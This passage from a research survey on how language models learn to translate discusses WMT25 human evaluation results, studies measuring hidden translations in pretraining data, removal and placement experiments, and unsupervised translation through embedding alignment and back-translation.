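| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.6 |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 78.0 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.6 | 60.2 |
| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 60.6 | 34.6 | 1.7 |

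Dedicated systems in the strict sense did badly. NLLB reached the human evaluation in only three language pairs, scoring 75.6 for Bhojpuri, 53.5 for Serbian and 24.1 for Icelandic. Gemini scored 94.9 for Bhojpuri. Two small networks that a team trained from scratch for translation didn't reach the human evaluation. NLLB has only 3.3 billion weights, so these results don't prove that a dedicated system of Gemini's size would do worse than Gemini. But hardly anyone seems to be building one. All but one of the teams outside the organising group used a generative language model.

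The main competition was between large general models and smaller language models tuned for translation. Algharb, a tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen 3 with 14 billion weights, took first place alone for English into Chinese and tied with Gemini for Ukrainian. For Italian, Gemini shared first place with GPT-4.1 and two tuned models, one of which was Shy-hunyuan-MT. Gemini was well ahead of the tuned models when translating into languages with less text, such as Icelandic and Estonian.

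Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for every language pair but one, but human judges put it in the leading group for only three: English into Italian, English into Korean and Czech into Ukrainian. A likely reason, according to Kocmi and colleagues' WMT25 findings, is that the team had used a version of xCOMET and a language-model judge as rewards in training, and the automatic ranking relied on methods closely related to both. The suspicion raised about this system in the previous section was therefore well founded.

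The largest reversal was in Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT had also ranked first there, but people gave it 3.2 points out of 100. GPT-4.1 got 77.0, close to the human translation, and Cohere's general model Command A got 74.0. Many systems wrote Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language, instead of the Egyptian dialect the task called for, and some metrics don't detect this error.

Translation training may have made the problem worse. A version of Command A that Cohere prepared for the competition scored only 34.6 for Egyptian Arabic, less than half the ordinary model's score. In other language pairs, the competition version usually did better. It scored about 6 points higher from English into Czech and about 2 points higher into Italian and Ukrainian, but about 1 point lower from Czech into German. It also picked its output from several candidates, so training doesn't explain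 the whole difference.

Another comparison also suggests that specialised training brings a modest benefit to a general model that already translates well, though not in every language. GemTrans is a translation-tuned version of Google's Gemma 3 27B. Human judges scored both systems in five language pairs, and GemTrans was ahead in four, by 0.6 to 5.8 points. For Czech it was 2.4 points behind.

### How far to trust the human scores

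A system that beats a human translation at WMT may still fall short of the best human work. Agencies prepared the human translations, which may not have been revised as carefully as a contract or a published novel would be. The texts were also unusually difficult. The human translations placed in the leading group for only six of 15 language pairs, which could reflect real mistakes or the judges' taste.

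The judges also disagreed with one another. The organisers had all the judges for a language score the same control passages and measured the correlation between their scores. The correlation was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but only 0.28 for Japanese and 0.23 for Chinese. For English into Czech and Czech into German there was a single judge, so this check was not possible. Averaging over hundreds of passages cancels out some of this noise, but small differences in the Chinese and Japanese rankings deserve little weight.

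The organisers rechecked the Serbian results because some judges had apparently marked down whole passages for being in the Latin alphabet, when the task required Cyrillic. A machine translation researcher with experience of human translation rescored 40 documents. Gemini again clearly beat the human translation, with fewer errors, while Claude 4 and ONLINE-B had probably been overrated. The researcher also marked especially natural and idiomatic passages, which made up about 4.2% of the words in the human translation and about 3.5% in Gemini's. The human translation therefore kept a small lead in a quality that error counts miss.

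The scores for fiction have a related weakness. Literary texts received the highest scores of any type, often above 95, but they hadn't been selected for difficulty, and judges who look for errors may give full marks to a translation that is correct but flat. Speech was the hardest type, probably because the systems worked from automatic transcripts with mistakes.

Gemini also had the advantage of more computation, because it reasoned at length before answering and the organisers didn't turn this off. It generated 16.4 million tokens at a cost of about $251, while GPT-4.1 generated 3.5 million for about $32. Nobody has established how much of Gemini's lead came from the extra reasoning. In Cohere's 2026 results, North Small Translate's score rose from 83.6 to 84.4 when it drafted a translation, looked for errors and corrected them, which is weak evidence that extra computation helps.

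### What developers disclose about translation data

These rankings measure how well models translate, but they don't show whether the models learned to do it by transfer, since a winning model may have been trained on translations. The WMT25 organisers list Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 without parameter counts. These systems are closed, so outsiders can't tell how much translated text they were trained on.

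Developers who sell translation tend to say more about their training. Qwen's (2025) announcement of a translation version of its Qwen3 model describes training on "trillions" of multilingual and translation tokens, followed by reinforcement learning. It gives one figure for both kinds of text, so the share of translations is unknown. But the training was clearly deliberate, and its scale was comparable to the entire pretraining of many general models.

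Teams at WMT25 could use any training data. The organisers recommended many collections of parallel text, including European Parliament proceedings, United Nations documents and translated web pages, and scored the sentence pairs for quality so that teams could discard bad ones. Sixteen teams also made artificial translations. One common method is back-translation, in which a machine translates real text from the target language into the source language. The resulting pair has a natural sentence in the language that the system must learn to write.

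Cohere reports that it built North Small Translate from the foundation of Command A+, a general model, by training it further in five steps. The first step, the only one that used human-made parallel data, taught the model to follow instructions and extended it to 14 more languages, including Hungarian and Icelandic. The other steps relied mainly on translations from other models. For each language, Cohere picked the model that translated into it best, had it translate the source texts, and kept only results that a judge model rated above 70 out of 100.

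After the first step, the model already translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so most documents had little left to teach it. Cohere threw out the easy ones. For the rest, it built pairs of good and bad translations:

1. The model in training drafts a translation.
2. A second model marks the errors. If it finds none, the document drops out.
3. A third model corrects the draft.
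4. The second and third models repeat their work until no major error remains, or for at most ten rounds.

Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to prefer the corrected version to its own draft. On the WMT25 texts, this step raised the model's average score over 14 languages from 76.2 to 80.1. The average was 71.3 after the first of the five steps and 81.8 after the last. Reinforcement learning, the fourth step, left the average almost unchanged and made translation worse in a few languages with less data, because the judge model that supplied the reward was weak in those languages.

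In Cohere's table, the general model Command A+ scored 76.5 on WMT26 and the translation model North Small Translate scored 83.6. The two share a foundation, so the special training apparently added about 7 points. The 76.5 doesn't measure transfer, however, because the foundation's training text or Command A+'s own post-training could have included translations.

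## How much translation is hidden in ordinary web text, and how much does it matter?

For translations hidden in ordinary web text to explain why models can translate, there must be enough of them, and models must do much worse without them. Briakou and colleagues made the largest count of these translations, searching the 780 billion tokens of text that Google assembled for PaLM. Half of this text came from social media conversations, just over a quarter from web pages, and the rest from books, Wikipedia, news and source code.

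### A census of PaLM's training text

Translations were rare in this text, so the researchers narrowed the search in steps:

1. They divided the text into instances. An instance is a document, or part of a long one, of at most 2,048 tokens, the most that PaLM processed at once during training.
2. A program labelled the language of every token. An instance counted as bilingual if it had at least ten English tokens in a row and at least five in a row from one of 44 other languages.
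3. In each bilingual instance, a neural network called LaBSE converted every sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, whatever their language. The researchers matched each sentence in the rarer language with the most similar sentence in the other, and kept the pair if the two were close enough.
4. Simple rules removed likely mistakes, such as pairs in which one sentence was more than twice as long as the other.

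The search classified 1.4% of instances as bilingual and found at least one translated pair in 0.34%. The paper reports over 30 million pairs in total, though its counts for individual languages add up to about 28 million. French, German and Spanish account for almost two thirds of the pairs. French has 6.6 million and Gujarati about 5,300. The true totals are higher, because the search covered only translations to or from English and excluded anything shorter than a sentence.

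Languages with more training text also had more translations in that text, with a correlation of 0.94. Models tend to translate best in these languages, so it is hard to tell whether the text itself or the translations in it are responsible.

Most bilingual text isn't translation. Briakou and colleagues read 100 of the English–French instances, and only 20 contained ordinary translations, such as a mathematics abstract in English followed by the same abstract in French. In another 20, the English and French were more loosely related, as in a forum thread about how to apologise in French for being disorganised. In 24, unrelated French and English texts happened to share a page, and in 21 the French consisted of names or references to French publications. Ten were code-switching, in which people mix two languages without translating. The other five were detection errors.

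Few translations were labelled, too. The researchers counted only about 4,300 preceded by a label such as "French:" or "Traduction:". Evidently a large model needs few labelled examples to learn that such a label in a prompt means a translation should follow, or it can infer this from other kinds of text.

To check the quality of the pairs, the researchers trained a small dedicated translation system on 3.3 million of the French–English ones. It scored 37.3 BLEU on the FLORES test, compared with 38.1 when trained on an equal number of pairs from a WMT collection and 42.0 when trained on all 41 million pairs in that collection. So the translations hidden in PaLM's training text are good enough to build a decent translation system. But PaLM itself scored 44.9 without any examples in the prompt, almost 8 points more than the system trained on its hidden translations. The gap could be due to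 PaLM's far larger size, its training on far more English, or its exposure to short translations that the search missed.

### Foreign text in "English" data

Even developers who want a purely English model have trouble keeping other languages out of its training data. Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, checked six collections of supposedly English text. These included OpenWebText, a public re-creation of GPT-2's training text, and C4, whose makers had already used a language detector to remove other languages. All six contained foreign text, ranging from about 300,000 to 406 million tokens. Foreign text made up only 0.78% of the training data for RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, and 0.22% for another model, T5.

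The researchers then read 200 of the lines that their detector had flagged in each collection. In OpenWebText, 175 were entirely in a foreign language and two contained translations, one of which was a vocabulary note giving the Japanese word for "college". In C4, four lines contained translations. These counts probably understate how much translation there is, because the researchers judged each line separately. A French line with its English version on the line above would have counted only as French.

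A stricter filter would not solve the problem, because it would discard more good English to catch more of the foreign text and would still miss some. In one collection of stories, 55 of the 200 lines flagged as foreign were English, many of them dialogue. Hundreds of gigabytes are too much to check by hand. Blevins and Zettlemoyer conclude that no model pretrained on web text at scale is truly monolingual.

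They also tested how well English models could label parts of speech in about 50 languages. RoBERTa did better in languages with more text in its training data, with rank correlations of 0.59 and 0.67 for its two sizes. Similarity to English was a much weaker predictor. This suggests that small amounts of foreign text matter, but labelling parts of speech is much easier than translating.

### Removing translations from small versions of PaLM

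Briakou and colleagues sorted PaLM's training text into four groups: English (84.4%), monolingual non-English text (14.1%), bilingual text without a detected translation (1.0%), and bilingual text with translations (0.5%). They then trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on about 105 billion tokens each. They first replaced the translations with other bilingual text, then all bilingual text with monolingual non-English text, and finally all non-English text with English.

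The table gives the average zero-shot BLEU scores from French, German, Spanish and Italian into English.

| Training text | 1 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| Without translations | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| Without any bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Without translations in their training data, the small model lost 59% of its score and the larger one only 8%. Even with five worked examples in the prompt, removing translations lowered the small model's score from 14.8 to 8.9 and the larger model's from 30.4 to 27.4. For translation out of English, also with five examples, the small model lost 12 chrF points and the larger one 3.

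Balashov's idea of shared structure between languages predicts this. But larger models are also better at learning from a few remaining translations, and the detector left word lists and short glosses in the text. The first replacement also increased the amount of other bilingual text by half, and some of that text, such as the forum thread about apologising, explains what foreign phrases mean. The experiment therefore tests what happens without most full-sentence translations, and removing every kind of translation could have a larger effect.

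The 8-billion-weight model trained on "English only" text still scored 17.3, so the filter may have missed a lot of foreign text, or the model may have needed very little. Its ability was mostly limited to languages written in the Latin alphabet, with scores of 23.1 from French but 7.4 from Russian and 0.6 from Arabic. The researchers suggest that it learned from foreign text the filter had missed, from similarities between words in the same alphabet, or both.

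Translations mattered more for some languages with non-Latin scripts, even at the larger size. Without them, the score for translating into English fell from 10.9 to 6.5 for Chinese and from 20.2 to 16.0 for Russian. But results for single languages are noisy. The Arabic score fell from 8.5 to 3.6 without translations, then recovered to 8.4 when the remaining bilingual text was also removed. No theory of how models learn to translate predicts this recovery, so it is probably due to chance.

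### Putting one kind of text back

In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining*, Shao, Tang and colleagues (2026) removed all the bilingual documents they could find from the training text and then restored one kind at a time. This is the most informative design so far because it shows which kind of text a model had been learning from. They trained twelve models from scratch, each with 1.35 billion weights, on text that was half English and half another language. The other language was German for four models, Spanish for four and French for four.

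To find bilingual documents, they first estimated how much of each document was in the second language. If $p$ is this share, the entropy

$$H = -p \log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

is zero for a document in one language and highest for an even mixture. Documents with an entropy above 0.1, about 5% of the text, went to Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion weights. It confirmed that about 2% of the whole collection was really bilingual and sorted these documents into three types:

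- **Parallel documents (14%)** give the same content in both languages. Among the largest English–French sources, archives of doctoral theses supplied about 35% of them, online dictionaries 15%, and travel sites such as Airbnb another 15%.
- **Code-switching documents (72%)** use both languages for related content without systematic translation. The researchers use the term broadly, so it covers forum discussions in two languages and also articles with foreign quotations or terms.
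- **Miscellaneous documents (14%)** mix unrelated content, such as an English article about forest fires with a French notice about updating Flash Player.

Parallel documents therefore made up about 0.3% of the collection, close to the share of PaLM's instances that contained a translation.

The models translated with five examples in the prompt. The table shows their BLEU scores.

| Direction | All text | No bilingual documents | Parallel documents restored | Code-switching restored |
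|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 16.2 | 5.0 | 17.0 | 4.6 |
| German to English | 24.6 | 14.5 | 21.3 | 14.9 |
| English to Spanish | 17.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 | 11.4 |
| Spanish to English | 21.4 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 16.0 |
| English to French | 25.4 | 12.1 | 22.7 | 17.4 |
| French to English | 28.6 | 15.3 | 28.8 | 18.7 |
| Published average | 22.3 | 9.8 | 20.2 | 12.4 |

The published averages in the last three columns are 0.5 to 1.5 points lower than the averages calculated from the rows, but this doesn't change the pattern. Removing 2% of the text cut the models' scores by more than half. Restoring the parallel documents, which made up only a seventh of the removed text, recovered most of that loss.

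Code-switching contributed little for German but made a real difference in the other two languages, although Shao and colleagues describe its contribution as minimal. From Spanish into English, it recovered 7.7 of the 13.1 points lost. Code-switching documents were about five times as common as parallel ones, so each contributed much less than a parallel document did.

Part of the loss came from answering in the wrong language. In a sample of 1,000 translations from English into German, the model trained on all the text answered in German 86.6% of the time. The model trained without bilingual documents did so 43.6% of the time, and most of its other answers were in English, even though the prompt included five examples of the task. Its German answers were also worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU compared with 17.4 for the first model. Either problem alone would have roughly halved the score. Models therefore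 seem to learn both when and how to translate from the hidden translations.

The researchers read 100 of the German answers and found that they usually kept the main statement but lost detail. One answer left "immediately" out of "The students should receive a grant immediately", and another changed "his kids" to "his family". The models had learned roughly how the languages correspond, but not precisely enough to translate well.

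Measurements inside the models support this. The researchers used the internal numbers a model computed for each of 3,000 sentences to find its closest match in the other language. Halfway through the network, that match was the correct translation 93.7% of the time for the model trained on all the text and 92.5% for the one trained without bilingual documents. For single words, accuracy fell further, from 68.7% to 55.1%. A model can evidently place sentences with the same meaning close together without seeing many translations, and still translate badly.

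Other abilities that involve two languages hardly changed. On XQuAD, where a model reads a passage in one language and answers a question in another, scores fell from 30.4 to 27.5. On MLQA, a similar test, they rose from 21.7 to 23.2. Scores on tests of reasoning and paraphrase recognition mostly changed by a point or two in either direction. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were close to guessing on several of these tests and so had little ability to lose. Paraphrase recognition, for instance, has two possible answers, and scores were mostly between 50% and 55%. The stable results on choosing a plausible ending for a story are more convincing, because the models did clearly better than chance on that test.

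### Single words and short glosses

In *The Reasonableness Behind Unreasonable Translation Capability of Large Language Model*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched mC4, a public collection of web text, for English–Chinese translations too short for the PaLM search to detect. In Chinese documents, for example, they used a commercial system to translate any English text into Chinese, then checked whether similar Chinese text appeared nearby. A typical find was "Beijing News (新京报)", a newspaper's name followed by the Chinese original in brackets. Documents with word-level translations like this outnumbered documents with translated sentences by about 12 to 1.

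They couldn't afford to train a large model from scratch on each kind of text, so they took two finished BLOOM models, with 560 million and 7.1 billion weights, and continued training them on one kind at a time. For each kind, they also trained a control model on the same amount of random text from the same collection. The table gives COMET scores for the smaller model with five examples in the prompt. Before the extra training, it scored 54.6 into English and 67.9 into Chinese.

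| Extra training text | Into English | Control | Into Chinese | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated sentences | 61.6 | 55.3 | 70.0 | 63.7 |
| Word-level glosses | 60.8 | 57.5 | 72.5 | 68.2 |
| Code-switching | 59.2 | 58.0 | 69.4 | 69.3 |

The model translated about as well after training on glosses as after training on translated sentences, and slightly better into Chinese. But there was about three times as much text with glosses, and the controls for glosses also scored higher than those for sentences. Compared with their controls, glosses raised scores by 3 to 4 points and translated sentences by about 6. The evidence that glosses help substantially is therefore stronger than the evidence that they help as much as translated sentences.

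With the larger BLOOM model, the advantage over the controls fell to 2.5 points or less for both kinds of translation. Removing translations from PaLM also had a smaller effect on larger versions, but the BLOOM result has a simpler explanation. The larger BLOOM model could already translate fairly well, so a little more training improved it less.

Fu and colleagues also trained a 560-million-weight model from scratch after deleting every Latin letter from the Chinese text and every Chinese character from the English. It was too weak to produce readable translations, so they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens that remain plausible at each step. The perplexity of the correct Chinese translation was 243 on its own and 180 when the prompt contained the English original and five worked examples, so the prompt evidently helped. This advantage disappeared when the researchers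 replaced all digits in the training text with words, such as "one" for "1". Digits shared by both languages may therefore help a model to connect them. The effect was very faint, and it didn't appear from Chinese into English.

### The position of translations in the training text

A translation helps much more when it appears next to its original. In *Just Go Parallel*, Qorib, Li and Ng (2025) trained models with 1.1 billion weights on about 167 billion tokens, most of them English. They inserted 4.5 billion tokens of English sentences and their Chinese or Indonesian translations into this text, varying only the placement of the sentences between models. The table gives BLEU scores for two of the four translation directions, with five examples in the prompt.

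| Parallel data | Indonesian to English | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Spread through training, translations separated | 13.9 | 3.8 |
| Paired, at the beginning | 21.0 | 18.6 |
| Paired, spread through training | 33.7 | 23.2 |
| Paired, at the end | 39.1 | 32.6 |

The second and fourth rows use the same sentences. In the second, each foreign sentence came before a random English sentence, and the scores were less than half those in the fourth.

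The third row makes early translations look more useful than they were, because the researchers reported whichever saved version of each model did best on a separate set of translations. The model in that row, which was trained on its translations at the start, learned to translate in the first 3% of training and then lost the ability completely while training on mostly English text. So a model may be trained on millions of translations and still be unable to translate at the end, if nothing later in its training text maintains the ability. Hidden translations in web text are normally spread throughout training, which should prevent this.

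Huang and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. They trained a 1.3-billion-weight model on English documents joined to their French translations for 100 billion tokens, then on separate English and French documents for another 20 billion. It scored 34.0 BLEU, compared with 19.3 for a model trained on separate documents throughout. The results probably differ because Huang and colleagues' model started with over twenty times as much paired text as Qorib and colleagues' model, and half of its later training text was French. In Qorib and colleagues' experiment, only 0.12% of the ordinary training text was Chinese and 0.19% was Indonesian, so that text would have done little to help the model retain either language.

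Models can also learn to translate in only one direction. When Qorib and colleagues ended training with English sentences followed by Indonesian ones, never the reverse, the model scored 44.3 translating into Indonesian but only 0.1 translating into English, even with five examples in the prompt. This was an extreme case, since the model saw billions of tokens in a single format just before the test, whereas web text contains translations in both orders.

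In the training text of the model without any added translations, some foreign words occurred at least once within 2,048 tokens of their English translation. The model translated these words correctly more often than other words that were equally common in that text. This fits the finding that glosses matter, though the comparison doesn't prove the glosses caused the difference.

*OPENSEAL* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) reports a stricter test. It started with OLMo 2, an open English model with 7 billion weights that had already trained on four trillion tokens, and continued its training on English sentences paired with their translations into ten languages, including Thai, Tamil and Chinese. A second run repeated this process but replaced each translation with unrelated text in the same language. The model still saw both languages side by side, but the two parts no longer meant the same thing.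 The average BLEU score was 22.0 out of English, compared with 31.1 in the first run, and 23.2 into English, compared with 38.0.

The mismatched text may itself have done some harm. It kept the usual format of a language label, a sentence, another label and another sentence, so it trained the model to follow an English sentence with an unrelated one. A third model, trained on ordinary monolingual text in these languages, provides a fairer comparison. It scored 24.2 when translating from English and 30.2 when translating into English. The model trained on real translations scored 7 to 8 points higher. That is still a large benefit for a 7-billion-parameter model, although it was deliberately given hundreds of millions of sentence pairs, far more than a model of this size would come across by accident.

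### Why the studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. Shao and colleagues conclude that models learn to translate from parallel documents, while Fu and colleagues stress single words. But Shao and colleagues classify a page from an online dictionary as a parallel document, and Fu and colleagues classify it as a set of word-level glosses, so both studies may have measured the benefit of the same pages. In the PaLM experiment, a dictionary without full sentences didn't count as a translation, so the models trained "without translations" could still learn from these dictionaries. This may be one reason the larger model did so well.

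The same problem affects code-switching. Shao and colleagues count even articles with foreign terms as code-switching, and writers often explain such terms by translating them. These translations could be why code-switched text helped with Spanish and French.

No filter removed every translation. By the entropy formula, a document with about 2% or less of its text in the second language falls below the threshold of 0.1, so a long English article could contain a translated French sentence and stay in the "monolingual" collection. The filter also checked each document on its own, so it would have missed a web page whose French version had its own address. Such separate translations can help a model learn to translate. Huang and colleagues trained a model on English documents and their French translations as separate texts, and it reached 22.4 BLEU after 200 billion tokens. Every French document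 in that experiment was a translation of an English one, which is far from true of ordinary web text. Still, the scores of about 10 BLEU that remained without bilingual documents don't prove that a model can learn to translate from unrelated texts.

Model size probably explains much of the rest. At around a billion weights, the removal experiments agree quite well. The smaller PaLM model lost 59% of its zero-shot score into English, and the models trained by Shao and colleagues lost 56% on average in both directions. But the PaLM model with 8 billion weights lost only 8%. It may have needed fewer examples because it had learned more from the structure that languages share. It may also have made better use of the glosses and stray translations that remained. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody measured how many remained or how much each one helped.

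There is fairly strong evidence that small models get most of their translation ability from a tiny amount of translated text. The evidence that larger models depend less on translations is much weaker, because it comes from comparing only two model sizes, with one training run for each mixture of text. The 8-billion-parameter model also trained on the same amount of text as the small one, which was too little for its size. With more training, both versions of the larger model would have improved, and the gap between them could have grown or shrunk.

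### What remains untested in larger models

None of these researchers trained a model with more than 8 billion weights without translations. PaLM was almost 70 times larger and was trained on about seven times as much text. The main obstacle is the amount of computing required. Each model trained by Shao and colleagues took about 6,100 hours on a single high-end chip. The computation needed for training grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so a model on PaLM's scale would take about 2,200 times as much as one of theirs, and a removal experiment needs at least two models.

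Nobody has trained a larger model on text filtered to remove single-word translations. The PaLM experiment used a model with 8 billion weights but left these glosses in, while the more thorough filtering was tested only on models with up to 1.35 billion. Nobody has added back small, known amounts of translation either, which a clean test would need. Shao and colleagues restored all the parallel documents or none.

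The evidence is thinnest for languages that are unlike English or have little text online. German, Spanish and French share an alphabet and many words with English, which makes it easier for a model to learn to translate them without seeing translations. For the 29 languages with the least text in the PaLM experiment, even the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the complete text averaged only 2.6 BLEU when translating into English without examples in the prompt. Removing the translations from the training text lowered this to 2.0, but we can't infer from a model that translates so badly how much a better one would lose.

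## Can translation be learned from separate texts in two languages?

No filter removes every translation from web text, so removal experiments can't settle whether a model could learn to translate from unrelated texts alone. Some researchers have instead built translation systems using only separate texts in two languages, with no dictionary or paired sentences. The best of these systems translated fairly well between English and French, so separate texts in these languages contain much of the information that translation requires. But the systems also used training steps that ordinary pretraining lacks.

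### Why the patterns match

A word embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program computes embeddings from text in one language by learning which words tend to appear near each other, so words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers. "Dog" and "cat" end up closer to each other than to "bread". French writers use "chien", "chat" and "pain" in much the same contexts as English writers use "dog", "cat" and "bread", so the French embeddings should form a similar pattern. But training doesn't determine the pattern's orientation, so the French pattern may be rotated relative to the English one.

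Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers per word. Suppose they had only two, so that each word was a point in a plane:

| English | Position | French | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (3, 1) | chien | (1, −3) |
| cat | (2, 2) | chat | (2, −2) |
| bread | (−1, 2) | pain | (2, 1) |

The distance from "dog" to "cat" is 1.4, from "cat" to "bread" 3.0, and from "dog" to "bread" 4.1. The French words form a triangle with the same side lengths. "Pain" is opposite the shortest side, so it must mean "bread". "Chat" is closer to "pain" than "chien" is, so "chat" means "cat" and "chien" means "dog". A quarter turn anticlockwise then moves each French word onto its translation. The same turn also translates words we didn't use in the matching. If "lait" is at (1, 2), the turn moves it to (−2, 1), and the nearest English word should be "milk".

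With real embeddings the fit is only approximate, so researchers look for the best rotation. Let the columns of $X$ be the embeddings of some French words, and the columns of $Y$ those of their English translations in the same order. The problem is to find

$$W^* = \arg\min_{W} \lVert WX - Y \rVert$$

where $W$ must be orthogonal, meaning a rotation, possibly with a reflection. The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared differences. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a product $U\Sigma V^T$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $\Sigma$ only stretches along the axes:

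$$W^* = UV^T, \qquad \text{where } U\Sigma V^T = YX^T$$

To see why, note that a rotation doesn't change the length of a vector. Making the distances small is therefore the same as making the sum of the dot products of $Wx_i$ and $y_i$ large. This sum equals $\sum_k \sigma_k z_{kk}$, where the $\sigma_k$ are the stretching factors in $\Sigma$, which are never negative, and the $z_{kk}$ are the diagonal entries of the orthogonal matrix $Z = V^T W^T U$. No entry of an orthogonal matrix exceeds 1, so the sum is largest when $Z$ is the identity matrix, which gives $W = UV^T$. For the three words above,

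$$YX^T = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & -14 \\ 9 & -5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W^* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

and this $W^*$ is the quarter turn.

### A first guess without a dictionary

The formula needs pairs of words that are already known to match. Early work used a dictionary of 5,000 pairs. Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, found a way to do without one. They used embeddings with 300 numbers per word, computed from each language's Wikipedia, and proceeded as follows:

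1. A small network called a discriminator receives an embedding and guesses whether it is a rotated source word or a target word. Training alternates between improving these guesses and adjusting $W$ to make them worse. When the discriminator can no longer tell the two apart, the two clouds of points roughly overlap.
2. Among the most frequent words, the program keeps pairs that are each other's nearest neighbours. Frequent words have more reliable embeddings.
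3. It treats these pairs as a dictionary and computes a better $W$ with the formula above.
4. To translate a word, it looks for the nearest word in the other language, with a correction for "hubs", words that lie close to a great many others.

The correction replaces the ordinary similarity between a rotated source word $Wx$ and a target word $y$ with

$$2\cos(Wx, y) - r(Wx) - r(y)$$

where $r$ is a word's average similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A word that is close to everything therefore loses its advantage.

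The table shows the percentage of 1,500 English test words for which the top candidate was a correct translation.

| English into | With 5,000 known pairs | Without a dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| French | 81.1 | 82.3 |
| German | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Russian | 51.7 | 44.0 |
| Chinese | 42.7 | 32.5 |
| Esperanto | 29.3 | 28.2 |

The dictionary did not improve accuracy for the three western European languages. It helped with Russian and Chinese, but accuracy for those two was still far lower, which suggests that the patterns themselves match less well.

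Accuracy also depended heavily on the choice of text. From English into Italian, the method without a dictionary got 66.2% right with embeddings from Wikipedia and 45.1% with embeddings from a general web collection. Conneau and colleagues attribute most of this gap to the text, since words probably occur together in similar ways in different Wikipedias. The Wikipedias are separate texts, but they cover many of the same subjects.

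Some methods get a first guess without a discriminator. *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes* (2018) reports significantly better alignments this way than with a discriminator, before any refinement. Other methods started from numerals, which many languages write the same way.

### From words to sentences

A word-by-word translation has the wrong word order and often the wrong words. Two teams found a way to improve it using only monolingual data: Lample, Conneau and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Machine Translation Using Monolingual Corpora Only*, and Artetxe, Labaka and colleagues (2017), in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*. Their systems differ in detail, but both have a single encoder for the two languages and combine the same three ingredients:

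1. **Initial alignment.** Aligned embeddings give the system a rough correspondence between words.
2. **Denoising.** The system receives a damaged sentence and has to restore it. Lample's team dropped each word with a probability of 10% and moved the others by up to three places. Artetxe's team swapped neighbouring words. This teaches the system what normal sentences look like in each language.
3. **Back-translation.** The system translates a real French sentence into English, however badly, and then learns to recover the French original from its own English output. It does the same with English sentences. As its translations improve, so does the training material for the next round.

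For each sentence $x$, in either language, the loss is roughly

$$L(x) = -\log P(x \mid C(x)) - \log P(x \mid T(x))$$

where $C(x)$ is the damaged sentence and $T(x)$ is the system's current translation of it into the other language. As long as $T(x)$ preserves some of the meaning, the system can learn to turn a faulty version into a good sentence.

Lample's team illustrates this with the French caption "une photo d'une rue bondée en ville". The word-by-word translation was "a photo a street crowded in city". After one round the system produced "a picture of a street crowded in a city", and after three, "a picture of a crowded street in a city".

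On the 2014 WMT test from English into French, Artetxe and colleagues' system scored 15.1 BLEU, compared with 6.3 for word-by-word translation. Denoising without back-translation scored only 5.3. Lample and colleagues' system also scored 15.1, about as high as the same network trained on 100,000 sentence pairs. It also needed the initial alignment. On a test of image captions, it scored 27.5 after one round, but only 8.8 without aligned embeddings or word-by-word translations to learn from.

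About half a year later, *Phrase-Based & Neural Unsupervised Machine Translation* (Lample, Ott and colleagues, 2018) raised the English–French score to 28.1. The system translated with a table of phrases and their likely translations rather than a neural network, and used a separate language model to choose the most natural combination. From French into English, its first version scored 17.5. One round of back-translation raised this to 26.2, and three more rounds added only another point.

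Because the method learns from the words around each word, it can confuse words that appear in similar contexts. The system built by Artetxe's team translated "octobre" as "May" and the number 1,073 as 1,064. Months appear in almost the same contexts as one another, as do large numbers. Back-translation can't be relied on to correct such errors, because a system that swaps May and October in both directions still recovers the original sentence. Lample and colleagues (2018) call the task ill-posed for this kind of reason, since there are many ways to match the sentences of two languages.

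A few real translations can improve a system trained on separate texts. When Artetxe's team added 10,000 sentence pairs to theirs, its French-to-English score rose from 15.6 to 18.6, while a comparable network trained on those pairs alone scored 1.9. With 100,000 pairs, the combined system scored 21.8 and the network trained on pairs alone scored 10.4. This is good evidence that monolingual text and translations complement each other, as Balashov expects them to in general language models.

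The texts in these experiments were not fully independent. Lample's first team split a parallel corpus in half, then took English sentences from one half and French sentences from the other. No sentence had its translation in the other collection, but the two collections matched almost perfectly in subject matter and style. The 2018 system and the one built by Artetxe's team used news from the same years. *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation Initialized by Unsupervised Statistical Machine Translation* (2018) acknowledges that its monolingual collections may contain human translations, which could help a system.

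### The same loop with GPT-3

*Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation with Generative Language Models Only* (Han, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2021) replaced the initial alignment with GPT-3's ability to translate. GPT-3 translated 1,024 sentences in each direction without examples. The researchers put three of these translations at a time into the prompt of a smaller model from the same family, which translated four million sentences in each direction. They fine-tuned the smaller model on its own translations, leaving the examples out of the prompt, and then trained it again with the pairs reversed. They finished with 40 rounds of back-translation. The table gives BLEU scores from English into French for the smallest and largest models they trained this way.

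| Stage | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three examples in the prompt | 1.2 | 14.3 |
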